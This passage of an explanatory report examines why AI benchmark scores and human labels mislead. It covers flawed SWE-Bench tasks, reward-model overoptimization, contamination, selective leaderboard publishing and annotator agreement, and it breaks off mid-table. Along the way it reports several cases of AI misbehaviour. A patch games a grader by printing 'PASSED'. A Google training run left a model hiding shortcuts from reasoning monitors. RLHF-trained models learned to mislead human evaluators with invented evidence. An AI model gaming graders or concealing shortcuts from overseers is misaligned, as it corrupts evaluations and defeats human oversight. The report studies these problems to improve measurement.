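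OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after five months, in July 2026 according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate group of engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true figure could be higher.

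OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds. The first example in the table is the diagram task from SWE-bench Verified, and the others are SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Dan and colleagues describe.

| Flaw | Usual result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | False fail | The tests import a function that the issue never mentions |
| Underspecified prompt | False fail | The test expects an app to be listed as "Sample", but the instructions never say to remove ".app" from "Sample.app" |
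| Low-coverage tests | False pass | The tests for a new cache cover only its errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes |
| Misleading prompt | False fail | The instructions say that a function will receive one type of object, and the test gives it another |

The agents and the engineers disagreed most about low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. These tests inflate scores, while the other three flaws mostly lower them, so a reader can't tell from "30% broken" whether a given system's score is too high or too low.

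Dan and colleagues have since repaired the benchmark. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, a much larger share than OpenAI's 30%, partly because their count includes 223 tasks in which they altered only the grading files. They kept rewritten instructions only if an engineer who had not seen the original solved the task from the new text alone and the solution passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain. One reason for such high scores is that the instructions now include details that were missing. No system in their earlier runs had solved the "Sample.app" task, but all five systems they tested did once the instructions mentioned removing ".app". Memorized solutions may also have helped, since the projects' fixes were public before the models existed.

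### How common are false fails?

METR's study seems to contradict OpenAI's. METR asked maintainers to review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. The tests had rejected a valid patch in only one task, so METR assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would have refused every failed patch.

Most of the conflict comes from which tasks each group examined. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which would include any task with impossible tests. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that OpenAI's 59.4% cannot be applied to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. METR's sample was small and not random, and one case in 27 is statistically compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 19%.

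The two groups also asked different questions. OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task's tests would reject some correct solution, while METR's maintainers asked whether a particular failed patch was any good. A task can have unfair tests even if most of the patches submitted for it are bad and deserve to fail.

Brand and Denain estimated in 2025 that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were invalid. Aggarwal and Hu checked the whole benchmark and flagged 23% of its tasks, along with 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. They gave two AI judges each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both predicted that some reasonable fix would fail the tests. On tasks whose status was already known, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. On average, the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the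 others.

Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests that seemed unfair, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. If all of those passing patches were correct, the top submissions would each gain 7 to 12 percentage points. But looser tests also let bad code through. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the ones they inspected were incomplete. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of regraded patches that were correct.

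False fails also matter more as systems improve. Suppose the tests for 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks reject every correct patch, the other tests are perfect, and each system correctly solves the same share of tasks in both groups.

| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 200 (40%) | 480 (96%) |
| Correct patches that the tests reject | 20 | 48 |
| Benchmark score | 36% | 86.4% |
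| Share of failures that are false fails | 20 of 320 (6%) | 48 of 68 (71%) |

Both systems face the same tests. When the weaker system's patches fail, they are nearly always bad, so METR's assumption that failed patches are bad was probably reasonable for the older models in its study. But flaws in the benchmark cause most of the stronger system's failures, and they would keep even a perfect system from scoring above 90%.

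### Proof checkers

Dan and colleagues call a coding task valid if every solution that follows the instructions passes and every other solution fails. Mathematics comes closest to this ideal. With a proof checker such as Lean, a mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the software verifies every step. An unusual proof can still pass, and unlike a set of unit tests, the checker covers every case. Software bugs aside, an accepted proof does prove the formal statement.

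The remaining risk is that the formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5, and the claim that *a* − *b* + *b* = *a* is false for natural numbers. No proof of it would pass, even though the claim is true for ordinary subtraction. Contradictory assumptions cause the opposite problem. If a theorem assumes that a number is both prime and divisible by four, any conclusion follows, so the checker would accept a proof of it.

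## What happens to a score once systems are trained or chosen to raise it?

A developer can train a system against a proof checker indefinitely, because no false proof will pass. Most other graders have flaws, and the damage a flaw does depends on how strongly developers optimize for the score.

The original SWE-Bench Pro software, for example, gave full marks to an agent that replaced Python with a script printing "PASSED". Suppose that one in a thousand of a system's patches exploits that flaw by chance. A developer who generates ten patches and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 1% chance of generating a fake. With 10,000 patches, at least one fake is almost certain, and no genuine patch can outscore it. In both cases, the grader scores 999 patches in 1,000 correctly.

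### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when authorities use them for control. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997. Donald Campbell likewise argued in 1976 that achievement tests could be good indicators under normal teaching, but not once test scores became the goal of teaching.

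How badly a measure fails depends on what its errors look like. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure *M* as the goal *G* plus an error *ξ*. If *G* and *ξ* are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, the expected goal for an output that scores *m* is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = average + (*m* − average) × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(*ξ*))

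If true quality and measurement error have equal variances, an output that scores 4 points above average is, on average, only 2 points better, so raising the score still helps. But if the errors are occasionally enormous, as with the fake patch, the highest scores may be mostly error. Among the top-scoring outputs, score and quality can even be negatively correlated.

Optimization can also push a system's outputs outside the range where the measure was correlated with the goal, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls "extremal" Goodhart. For instance, among chatbot answers of ordinary length, longer ones may be more thorough, so a grader that favours length agrees with people. If training then stretches the answers to 3,000 words, that agreement can disappear. A metric's correlation with human ratings is therefore limited evidence that the metric will stay reliable during training, because training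 can produce outputs very different from those the researchers sampled.

Developers raise scores by training systems to score higher, letting test answers into the training data, and trying many versions and publishing the best.

### Training against a proxy

Because people can't rate every answer a chatbot gives during training, developers collect human choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to earn a high predicted reward, which is a proxy for what people want.

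Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure when systems are optimized to raise it. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

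One method was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The researchers measured the amount of optimization by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed these curves:

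Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

Here *α* sets how fast true quality improves at first, and *β* sets how fast over-optimization reduces that gain. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Under the best-of-*n* formula, true quality peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting level at *d* = *α*/*β*, while the proxy reward keeps rising. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, choosing among about 150 answers gives the peak gain of 1.0, and choosing among 60,000 reduces the gain to 0.66.

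Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to 60,000. They also point out that normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it would only make the proxy exaggerate the gain. The proxies must have had another flaw, such as heavier-tailed errors or a correlation that broke down on answers unlike the original ones. The study's main weakness is that the "true" reward was another model's score, so the curve shows how two imperfect graders diverge rather than where human satisfaction would peak.

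Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the achievable true gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* passes roughly log *M*, more optimization brings no further true gain and may do harm. More data raises the ceiling, but very slowly. Ignoring constants, a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion to double it.

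Developers can also train on the scores of an AI judge that checks each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. The argument for cheap metrics was that the biases of two similar systems nearly cancel when their scores are compared. Training undermines that argument because it can increase the bias of the new version. If the judge favours long answers, the new version will write longer answers than the old one, and the difference in their scores will overstate any improvement.

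*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same rise and fall as Gao and colleagues when it tested a model on medical questions from outside its training set. Both the gold and proxy scores rose until about step 240 of training, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. The proxy score then rose to 72%, while the gold score averaged 28.2% over steps 400 to 600. Luck probably exaggerates this drop a little, because the peak is the highest of many measurements. But luck can't explain the drop on science questions, where the gold score peaked at 67.5% and averaged 50.4% over the same later steps.

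True quality doesn't always rise first. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning and checked it early on against 84 held-out examples:

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

With so few examples, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 5 points. A comparison on 320 examples before and after training is much more convincing. After training, the model got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

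A developer who picks the training method with the higher proxy score can pick the worse one. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tests a method that puts less weight on the proxy where an independent check gives reason to doubt it. The new method scored 0.549 on the proxy and ordinary training scored 0.564, but an independent judge gave the new method 0.317 and ordinary training 0.271. That judge could have biases too, but neither system had trained against it.

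### Google's misplaced penalty

Developers sometimes optimize a measurement by accident. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, meaning shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

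Hacking-related terms, which Google used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on LessWrong (Cheng, 2026). Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have seen a big improvement. But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number it didn't mention roughly quadrupled.

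This was a small run that did not feed into any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty could not reach the reasoning, and open discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty made the model discuss its shortcuts less openly, but weaker evidence that it made the model take more of them, since reinforcement learning can encourage shortcuts anyway. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

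### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data, and it can happen by accident. For example, SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, and AI developers train on public code. A model trained on the fix for a bug can reproduce it, and its score then partly reflects memory instead of coding ability.

OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its staff considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter named edit_only, which isn't explicitly requested in the task description. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and skill alone would not have produced that name. Contamination can thus hide the unfair tests described in the previous section, because a model that has memorized the official fix can pass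 them.

Evaluators can test for contamination by checking whether a model can recite benchmark material word for word. In the study it published in February 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task in the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task and its official fix, and 15 turns to draw out details by varying its prompts. One AI judge rated how much the questioned model had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Staff then read the strongest cases that OpenAI published.

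All three models reproduced fixes or task text. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix word for word, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment exactly. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". A good programmer could guess half of the official fix from that hint, but the model also included the other half, which covers a missing password.

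These results show that each model had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not report how many, so we can't estimate from them how much contamination raised the scores. A negative result would also be weak evidence against contamination, because a model can learn something useful from a text without being able to recite it. The same probe found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

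Evaluators can get a better estimate of the size of the effect by writing new tasks after a model's training cutoff and comparing its scores on the old and new sets. The new tasks may be harder, so it helps to include a model that can't have seen either set. Suppose a recent model scores 90% on the old tasks and 75% on the new ones, while a model trained before either set existed scores 60% and 57%. If the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by about 3 points, the remaining 12 points of the recent model's drop are probably due to exposure to the old tasks. Once the new tasks are published, later models may train on them too, so evaluators have to keep writing more.

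Rewriting existing test items takes less work than writing new ones. An evaluator changes the names and numbers in a mathematics problem, or rewords a question without changing its answer, and sees whether the score falls. A large fall suggests that the model had memorized the original wording. But the score can also fall because the rewriting introduced mistakes or made the arithmetic harder, and a model that remembers the solution method may do just as well on the new version.

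### Publishing the best of many

A company can raise its published score without improving any model if it tests many versions and publishes only the highest result. This happened on Chatbot Arena, a leading public leaderboard for chatbots. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into ratings.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test several unreleased models at once and withhold the results they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor of Meta's on the leaderboard.

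Suppose all 27 versions were equally good, with a true rating of 1,200, and each measured rating had an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 11 points. The highest of the 27 errors would average 2.0 standard errors above zero, so the top-scoring version would score about 1,222. In this typical case, the usual 95% interval would run from 1,200 to 1,244 and barely reach the true rating.

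| Equally good versions tested | Expected gain from publishing the best, in standard errors | In rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 28 |

The 11 points are realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the site, which rated them 1,069 and 1,052, each with a margin of about 20 points. A 17-point gap is unremarkable with margins that wide, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

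Real versions are rarely equally good, and choosing the best one is sensible product development. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, and some of that gap may reflect quality. By the formula for *G* and *M*, if the true ratings of the versions vary as much as the errors do, about half of the winner's lead over the average version is real. The published rating still overstates the winner's quality, and a rival that submitted only one version doesn't get this advantage.

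The bonus is smaller when the versions share their errors. On a fixed benchmark they all answer the same questions, and versions of one model tend to fail on the same ones. If their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the expected bonus is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a correlation of 0.46 between the scores of five related models, which would reduce the bonus for 27 versions from 2.0 to about 1.5 standard errors. When they treated the subjects in one benchmark, rather than the individual questions, as the random sample, the correlation was 0.92, which would reduce the bonus to about 0.6 standard errors. On Chatbot Arena, different voters judge each version on different prompts, so the errors are probably closer to independent.

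Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that a model on another site, the Open LLM Leaderboard, was better than the one ranked just below it. Even before any allowance for selection, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support. Hidden testing therefore matters mainly for the few leads that would otherwise be convincing.

Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing everything is more important, because with a limit of three, a company that published only its best result would still gain 0.85 standard errors on average.

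### Does training for a benchmark build real skill?

Training a system for a benchmark that tests something useful should make it more useful, and the evidence partly supports this. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose before it fell, and the medical model in *Rubric Dropout* kept improving for 240 steps. Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026) argues that each generation of coding models makes both real gains and gains specific to the benchmark's format, and that only tasks the models were not optimized for can separate the two. The article offers no data, but it proposes the right test.

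Singh and colleagues ran a version of that test by fine-tuning a model on a fixed amount of data and varying how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test set built to resemble the site, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but brought only limited benefits on other tasks. Most of the gain was therefore specific to Arena-style questions. The model may still have really improved at what Arena visitors ask for, which would benefit a company whose customers ask similar things.

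A more decisive test would keep the skill the same and change everything else. To check a gain on SWE-bench, an evaluator could collect bugs from private projects that the model has never seen and have maintainers judge the patches. Suppose the model's benchmark score rises from 60% to 80%. If its success rate on the private bugs rises from 40% to 55%, much of the improvement is real. If that rate rises only to 42%, most of the improvement is probably specific to the benchmark. A point on one scale may not equal a point on the other, so the evaluator should also look at how much other models gained on both. This comparison assumes that a model behaves the same when it recognizes a test, which isn't always true.

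Individual outputs can also help. Some successes, such as supplying a parameter name that the task never mentions, can't come from skill. Changes in style can be revealing too, as when the legal model added citations and jargon while its accuracy fell sharply.

The outside tasks stay independent only while nobody uses them to choose between systems. If a developer runs 27 equally good versions on a private test set and releases the one that scores highest, its expected score on that set will also be inflated, by up to two standard errors.

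## Why can annotators agree closely and still be wrong?

Many of the checks described so far depend on human labels. Researchers validate metrics against people's ratings, and developers train reward models on people's choices. Teams usually check the labels by having several annotators label the same items and measuring how closely they agree.

Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. Most of those who managed annotators calculated agreement and tried to raise it, although some acknowledged that annotators can agree on wrong labels. They felt that outsiders often wouldn't accept their data as valid without high agreement.

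### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators check 100 chatbot answers, 30 of which are wrong. Ten of the wrong answers have obvious errors, such as placing Paris in Germany. The other 20 have subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong date in a well-written paragraph. Both annotators reject the ten with obvious errors and accept the 20 with subtle ones. Each also rejects a different correct answer.

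| | B rejects | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A rejects | 10 | 1 |
| A accepts | 1 | 88 |

Percent agreement is the share of items that get the same label from both annotators, here 98%. Some of that could be coincidence, because two people who accept nearly everything will usually agree even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

*κ* = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

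*P*ₒ is the observed agreement. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if each annotator labeled answers at random but kept their own rejection rate. Each rejects 11 answers in 100, so *P*ₑ is 0.11² + 0.89² = 0.804, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or 0.90. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

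*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and on numerical scales it can treat a near miss as a smaller disagreement. In the example, *D*ₒ is 0.02 and *D*ₑ is 0.197, so alpha is also 0.90. Alpha and kappa are nearly equivalent for two annotators with complete data, though *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, calls them equivalent. They differ slightly because kappa uses each annotator's own rate of rejection, while alpha pools all the labels.

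A kappa above 0.80 is commonly called "almost perfect". Yet both annotators accept 88 of the 100 answers, including 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Kappa between either annotator and the truth is just 0.39.

Now suppose annotator A learns to catch all 20 subtle errors. Kappa between the two annotators falls from 0.90 to 0.37, although A's labels have improved. A team that judged its annotators by agreement might well retrain A.

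Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. In *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026), two annotators checked 240 AI-written texts about bushfires. They agreed 90.8% of the time on whether a text overstated someone's legal status, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.558. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports four sets of labels in which fewer than 14% were positive. In all four, raw agreement exceeded 85% but alpha was below 0.45. Such coefficients are also unstable in small samples with rare labels. If annotator A had missed one of the ten obvious errors, kappa would have been 0.84 instead of 0.90.

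### Shared and private error

A simple model explains how agreement and validity can move in opposite directions:

rating = truth + shared error + private error

Shared error is a mistake that everyone on the panel makes about an item, such as overrating an answer because it is well written. Private error differs from one annotator to the next. This two-part model is a simpler version of the one in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), which divides the error in a label into parts that come from the item, the annotator's lasting tendencies, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Its example of item-level error is an ambiguous claim that two annotators misjudge in the same way.

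Suppose each rating is the sum of the truth, an error all raters share and an error private to each rater, and that these are independent, each with a variance of 1 across items. The correlation between two raters is the variance they have in common divided by the total, or 2/3. Averaging five raters reduces the private variance to 0.2 but does not reduce the shared error. The average has a reliability of 2/2.2, or 0.91, but its correlation with the truth is only 1/√2.2, or 0.67.

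| | With shared error | Without shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Measurement reliability of a five-person average | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Correlation of that average with the truth | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| The same with unlimited raters | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The panel without shared error agrees less but is much closer to the truth. Adding more annotators who share the same error barely helps the other panel, because its correlation with the truth can never exceed 0.71.

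Agreement depends on the sum of the variance in the true values and the variance in the errors annotators share, so evaluators can't tell from one panel's ratings how large each variance is. They need outside information, such as answers with planted errors or a second panel with a different background. Panels of language models have the same problem. In *NepPlural* (2026), three models agreed on labels that human references showed to be wrong.

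### Two consistent panels that disagreed

SummEval is a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries that Fabbri and colleagues released in 2021. Sixteen systems each summarized the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers (people recruited online for small paid tasks) rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that the expert and crowdworker panels were each internally consistent. The measurement reliability of the experts' average rating ranged from 0.71 for relevance to 0.96 for consistency, and that of the crowdworkers' average was 0.82 or 0.83 on all four qualities. But the two averages barely correlated, at 0.006 to 0.072. Random noise can't explain this, because correcting the highest correlation for noise in both panels raises it only to about 0.09.

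Narayanan then found that the system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% in the crowdworkers' ratings, which is what chance alone would produce. The article being summarized accounted for 11% to 16% of the variance in the crowdworkers' ratings, against 6% expected by chance. The crowdworkers seem to have responded partly to the articles, which were the same for all 16 systems, so their ratings are no use for ranking the systems.

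Even so, most of what the crowdworkers agreed about remains unexplained. Narayanan ruled out summary length and a general impression of quality as explanations. A clerical error could also be responsible, but the study does not test for one. If someone had attached the crowdworkers' ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles, the data would show a similar pattern of high agreement within the panel, some effect of the article, and no effect of the system.

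Agreement would have been a poor guide to which panel to use. In the first round of rating, the experts' alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowdworkers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 only in a second round, when the experts could see one another's earlier scores. The panels therefore differed in procedure as well as expertise, and some of the experts' consistency may have come from seeing those scores rather than from skill. Narayanan does not claim that either panel was right.

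This comparison also comes from a single dataset. Narayanan checked 13 datasets that researchers use to validate AI judges, and only SummEval allowed this comparison for individual items. Freitag and colleagues had already found in 2021 that professional translators and crowdworkers ranked translation systems substantially differently, but those two groups followed different procedures too.

### Fluent and confident answers

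Annotators can miss the same errors when they all use the same shortcut, such as judging an answer by how well it is written. That takes seconds, while checking the facts takes much longer.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone conceals factual errors. They instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then had crowdworkers mark the errors without seeing those instructions. For comparison, the researchers labelled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers found too few factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They counted more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers counted fewer.

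The study's ordinary quality checks gave little sign that the annotators were wrong. In an earlier round, agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to be more stable than kappa when labels are rare, and the researchers considered that good. The crowdworkers also passed more than 97% of the attention checks, which paired a normal answer with one written for a different prompt. The study's main weakness is that the reference labels came from the researchers, who had a hypothesis to test.

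In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. Other people had already worked out the right answers without a time limit. Training the model to win human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) hardly changed how often it was right. But the share of its wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, partly because the model learned to select or invent supporting evidence.

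In a second task, ten students judged whether programs were correct. Their judgments correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If correctness had been the only thing their judgments had in common, the correlation between them would have been 0.49², or 0.24. More than half of their agreement must therefore have come from something other than correctness.

The students' errors probably came from how they tested the programs. They typically wrote two or three simple tests, and their judgments correlated more closely with whether a program passed the two easiest official tests (0.59) than with whether it was correct. Most of them would have missed a bug that appeared only on unusual inputs.

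Both studies used models that are now very old, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators worked under time pressure. More recently, *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested a different surface cue, labels saying whether a person, an AI or both had written a comment. People and language models judged comments that contained logical fallacies, with varying labels. The labels biased people's judgments more than the models'. The presence of a fallacy also affected people's confidence in their judgments much less than it affected their ratings of the logic, so asking annotators how sure they are may be a weak way to find their mistakes.

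### Labels that annotators only confirm

Annotators also make the same mistakes when someone suggests the same wrong label to all of them. This happened with ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. Its designers searched the web for the name of each class, such as a breed of dog, then asked annotators whether each image contained that object. The annotators did not know the other classes.

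Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, asked annotators the same kind of yes-or-no question about 10,000 ImageNet images, but tried several labels for each image. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators confirmed some other label at least as often as the official one. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and most people shown a terrier and the name of a similar breed will say yes. When annotators had to choose among the labels, they selected far fewer.

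A large majority of yes votes therefore showed that a label was plausible, but not that it was the best one. For many images, the label effectively came from the search results. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected more careful labels for the benchmark's validation images. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on these labels than on the original ones.

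Suggested labels now often come from a language model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations, with five people labelling each quote. Some workers saw no suggestions, and others saw labels from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, so the labels chosen by at least three of the five overlapped more with the model's than when nobody saw suggestions.

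The suggestions did not make the crowdworkers faster, but most groups that received them felt more confident. When the researchers used the assisted labels to grade language models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. A developer who built a test set this way could report a better score for the same model.

The experiment shows that people who review a model's labels are not an independent check on that model. Their closer agreement with the model doesn't prove that the labels got worse, though. The themes were open to interpretation, and some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. The crowdworkers also failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without.

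*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) found that AI suggestions raised agreement between annotators labelling videos from 0.62 to 0.67 on a chance-corrected measure. Their agreement with a consensus reference was almost the same with suggestions (0.64) as without (0.63). That reference included the labels being tested, so it can't show whether either group was more accurate.

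### Guidelines and expertise

Annotation teams often respond to low agreement by making their guidelines stricter. This helps if the new rule captures what the team wants to measure, but a crude rule can replace private error with shared error. Suppose annotators rate how helpful answers are. Their ratings have no shared error and a private error variance of 1, so they correlate at 0.50. The team then tells them to count how many of the user's questions each answer addresses. If this rule cuts the private error variance to 0.2 but adds a shared error with variance 1, the correlation between annotators rises to 0.91, but the correlation of a five-person average with the truth falls from 0.91 to 0.70.

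A researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed described such a trade-off. Her team was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. Speakers kept interrupting one another, which made it hard to label individual sentences, so the team switched to longer passages to increase agreement. But a passage with three such references then counted only once, although she believed that repetition affects how listeners respond.

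Vague guidelines can also lead annotators to the same wrong reading. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compared how experts, students, crowdworkers and a language model labelled opinions in text. It found systematic misinterpretations and attributed them to remaining ambiguities in the guidelines, though it did not test different versions of the guidelines. According to *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), Parmar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the level of detail in guidelines changed the labels significantly, and that more detail did not necessarily help.

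Annotators who lack the same knowledge can also miss the same errors, and a team can't always find experts by asking annotators whether they are experts. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) had people decide whether "they" was singular or plural in a text. Crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English were right 68.5% of the time, and other crowdworkers 69.0%. Students the researchers recruited locally were right 80.8% of the time. The researchers suspect that the recruitment website's question about "English language" expertise did not make clear that it meant linguistics.

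Experts have blind spots too. James warns that a panel of similar experts may agree closely while amplifying the biases they share.

Still, agreed labels are often right. In *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026), two annotators classified how papers misreport the work they cite. A machine-learning expert then reviewed the labels they agreed on and confirmed 83.3% in one part of the dataset and all of them in the other. The first figure comes from a sample of only 15 citations, so the expert probably rejected two of 12 agreed labels. The expert also seems to have reviewed existing labels instead of labeling the citations afresh, a procedure that let errors through in ImageNet. The result is encouraging for tasks like this one, in which a careful reader can compare the citation with its source.

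### Five sources of bad labels

Harvey and colleagues used interviews and a review of 132 publications on annotation quality to sort problems with labels by cause. The definitions and remedies below are theirs, but the examples are invented. Each example shows how the problem can occur even when annotators agree.

| Source | Definition | Example with high agreement | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
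| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Tired annotators all judge a review's tone from keywords and misread the same sarcastic ones | Retrain annotators, give feedback or exclude some |
| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | Everyone takes "accurate" to cover figures but not quotations | Improve the instructions or categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Everyone accepts a claim about a document that they cannot see | Prepare the data differently or remove the item |
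| Subjectivity | The label depends on personal values, beliefs or assumptions | Annotators from one region all find a joke harmless | Improve the instructions or categories |
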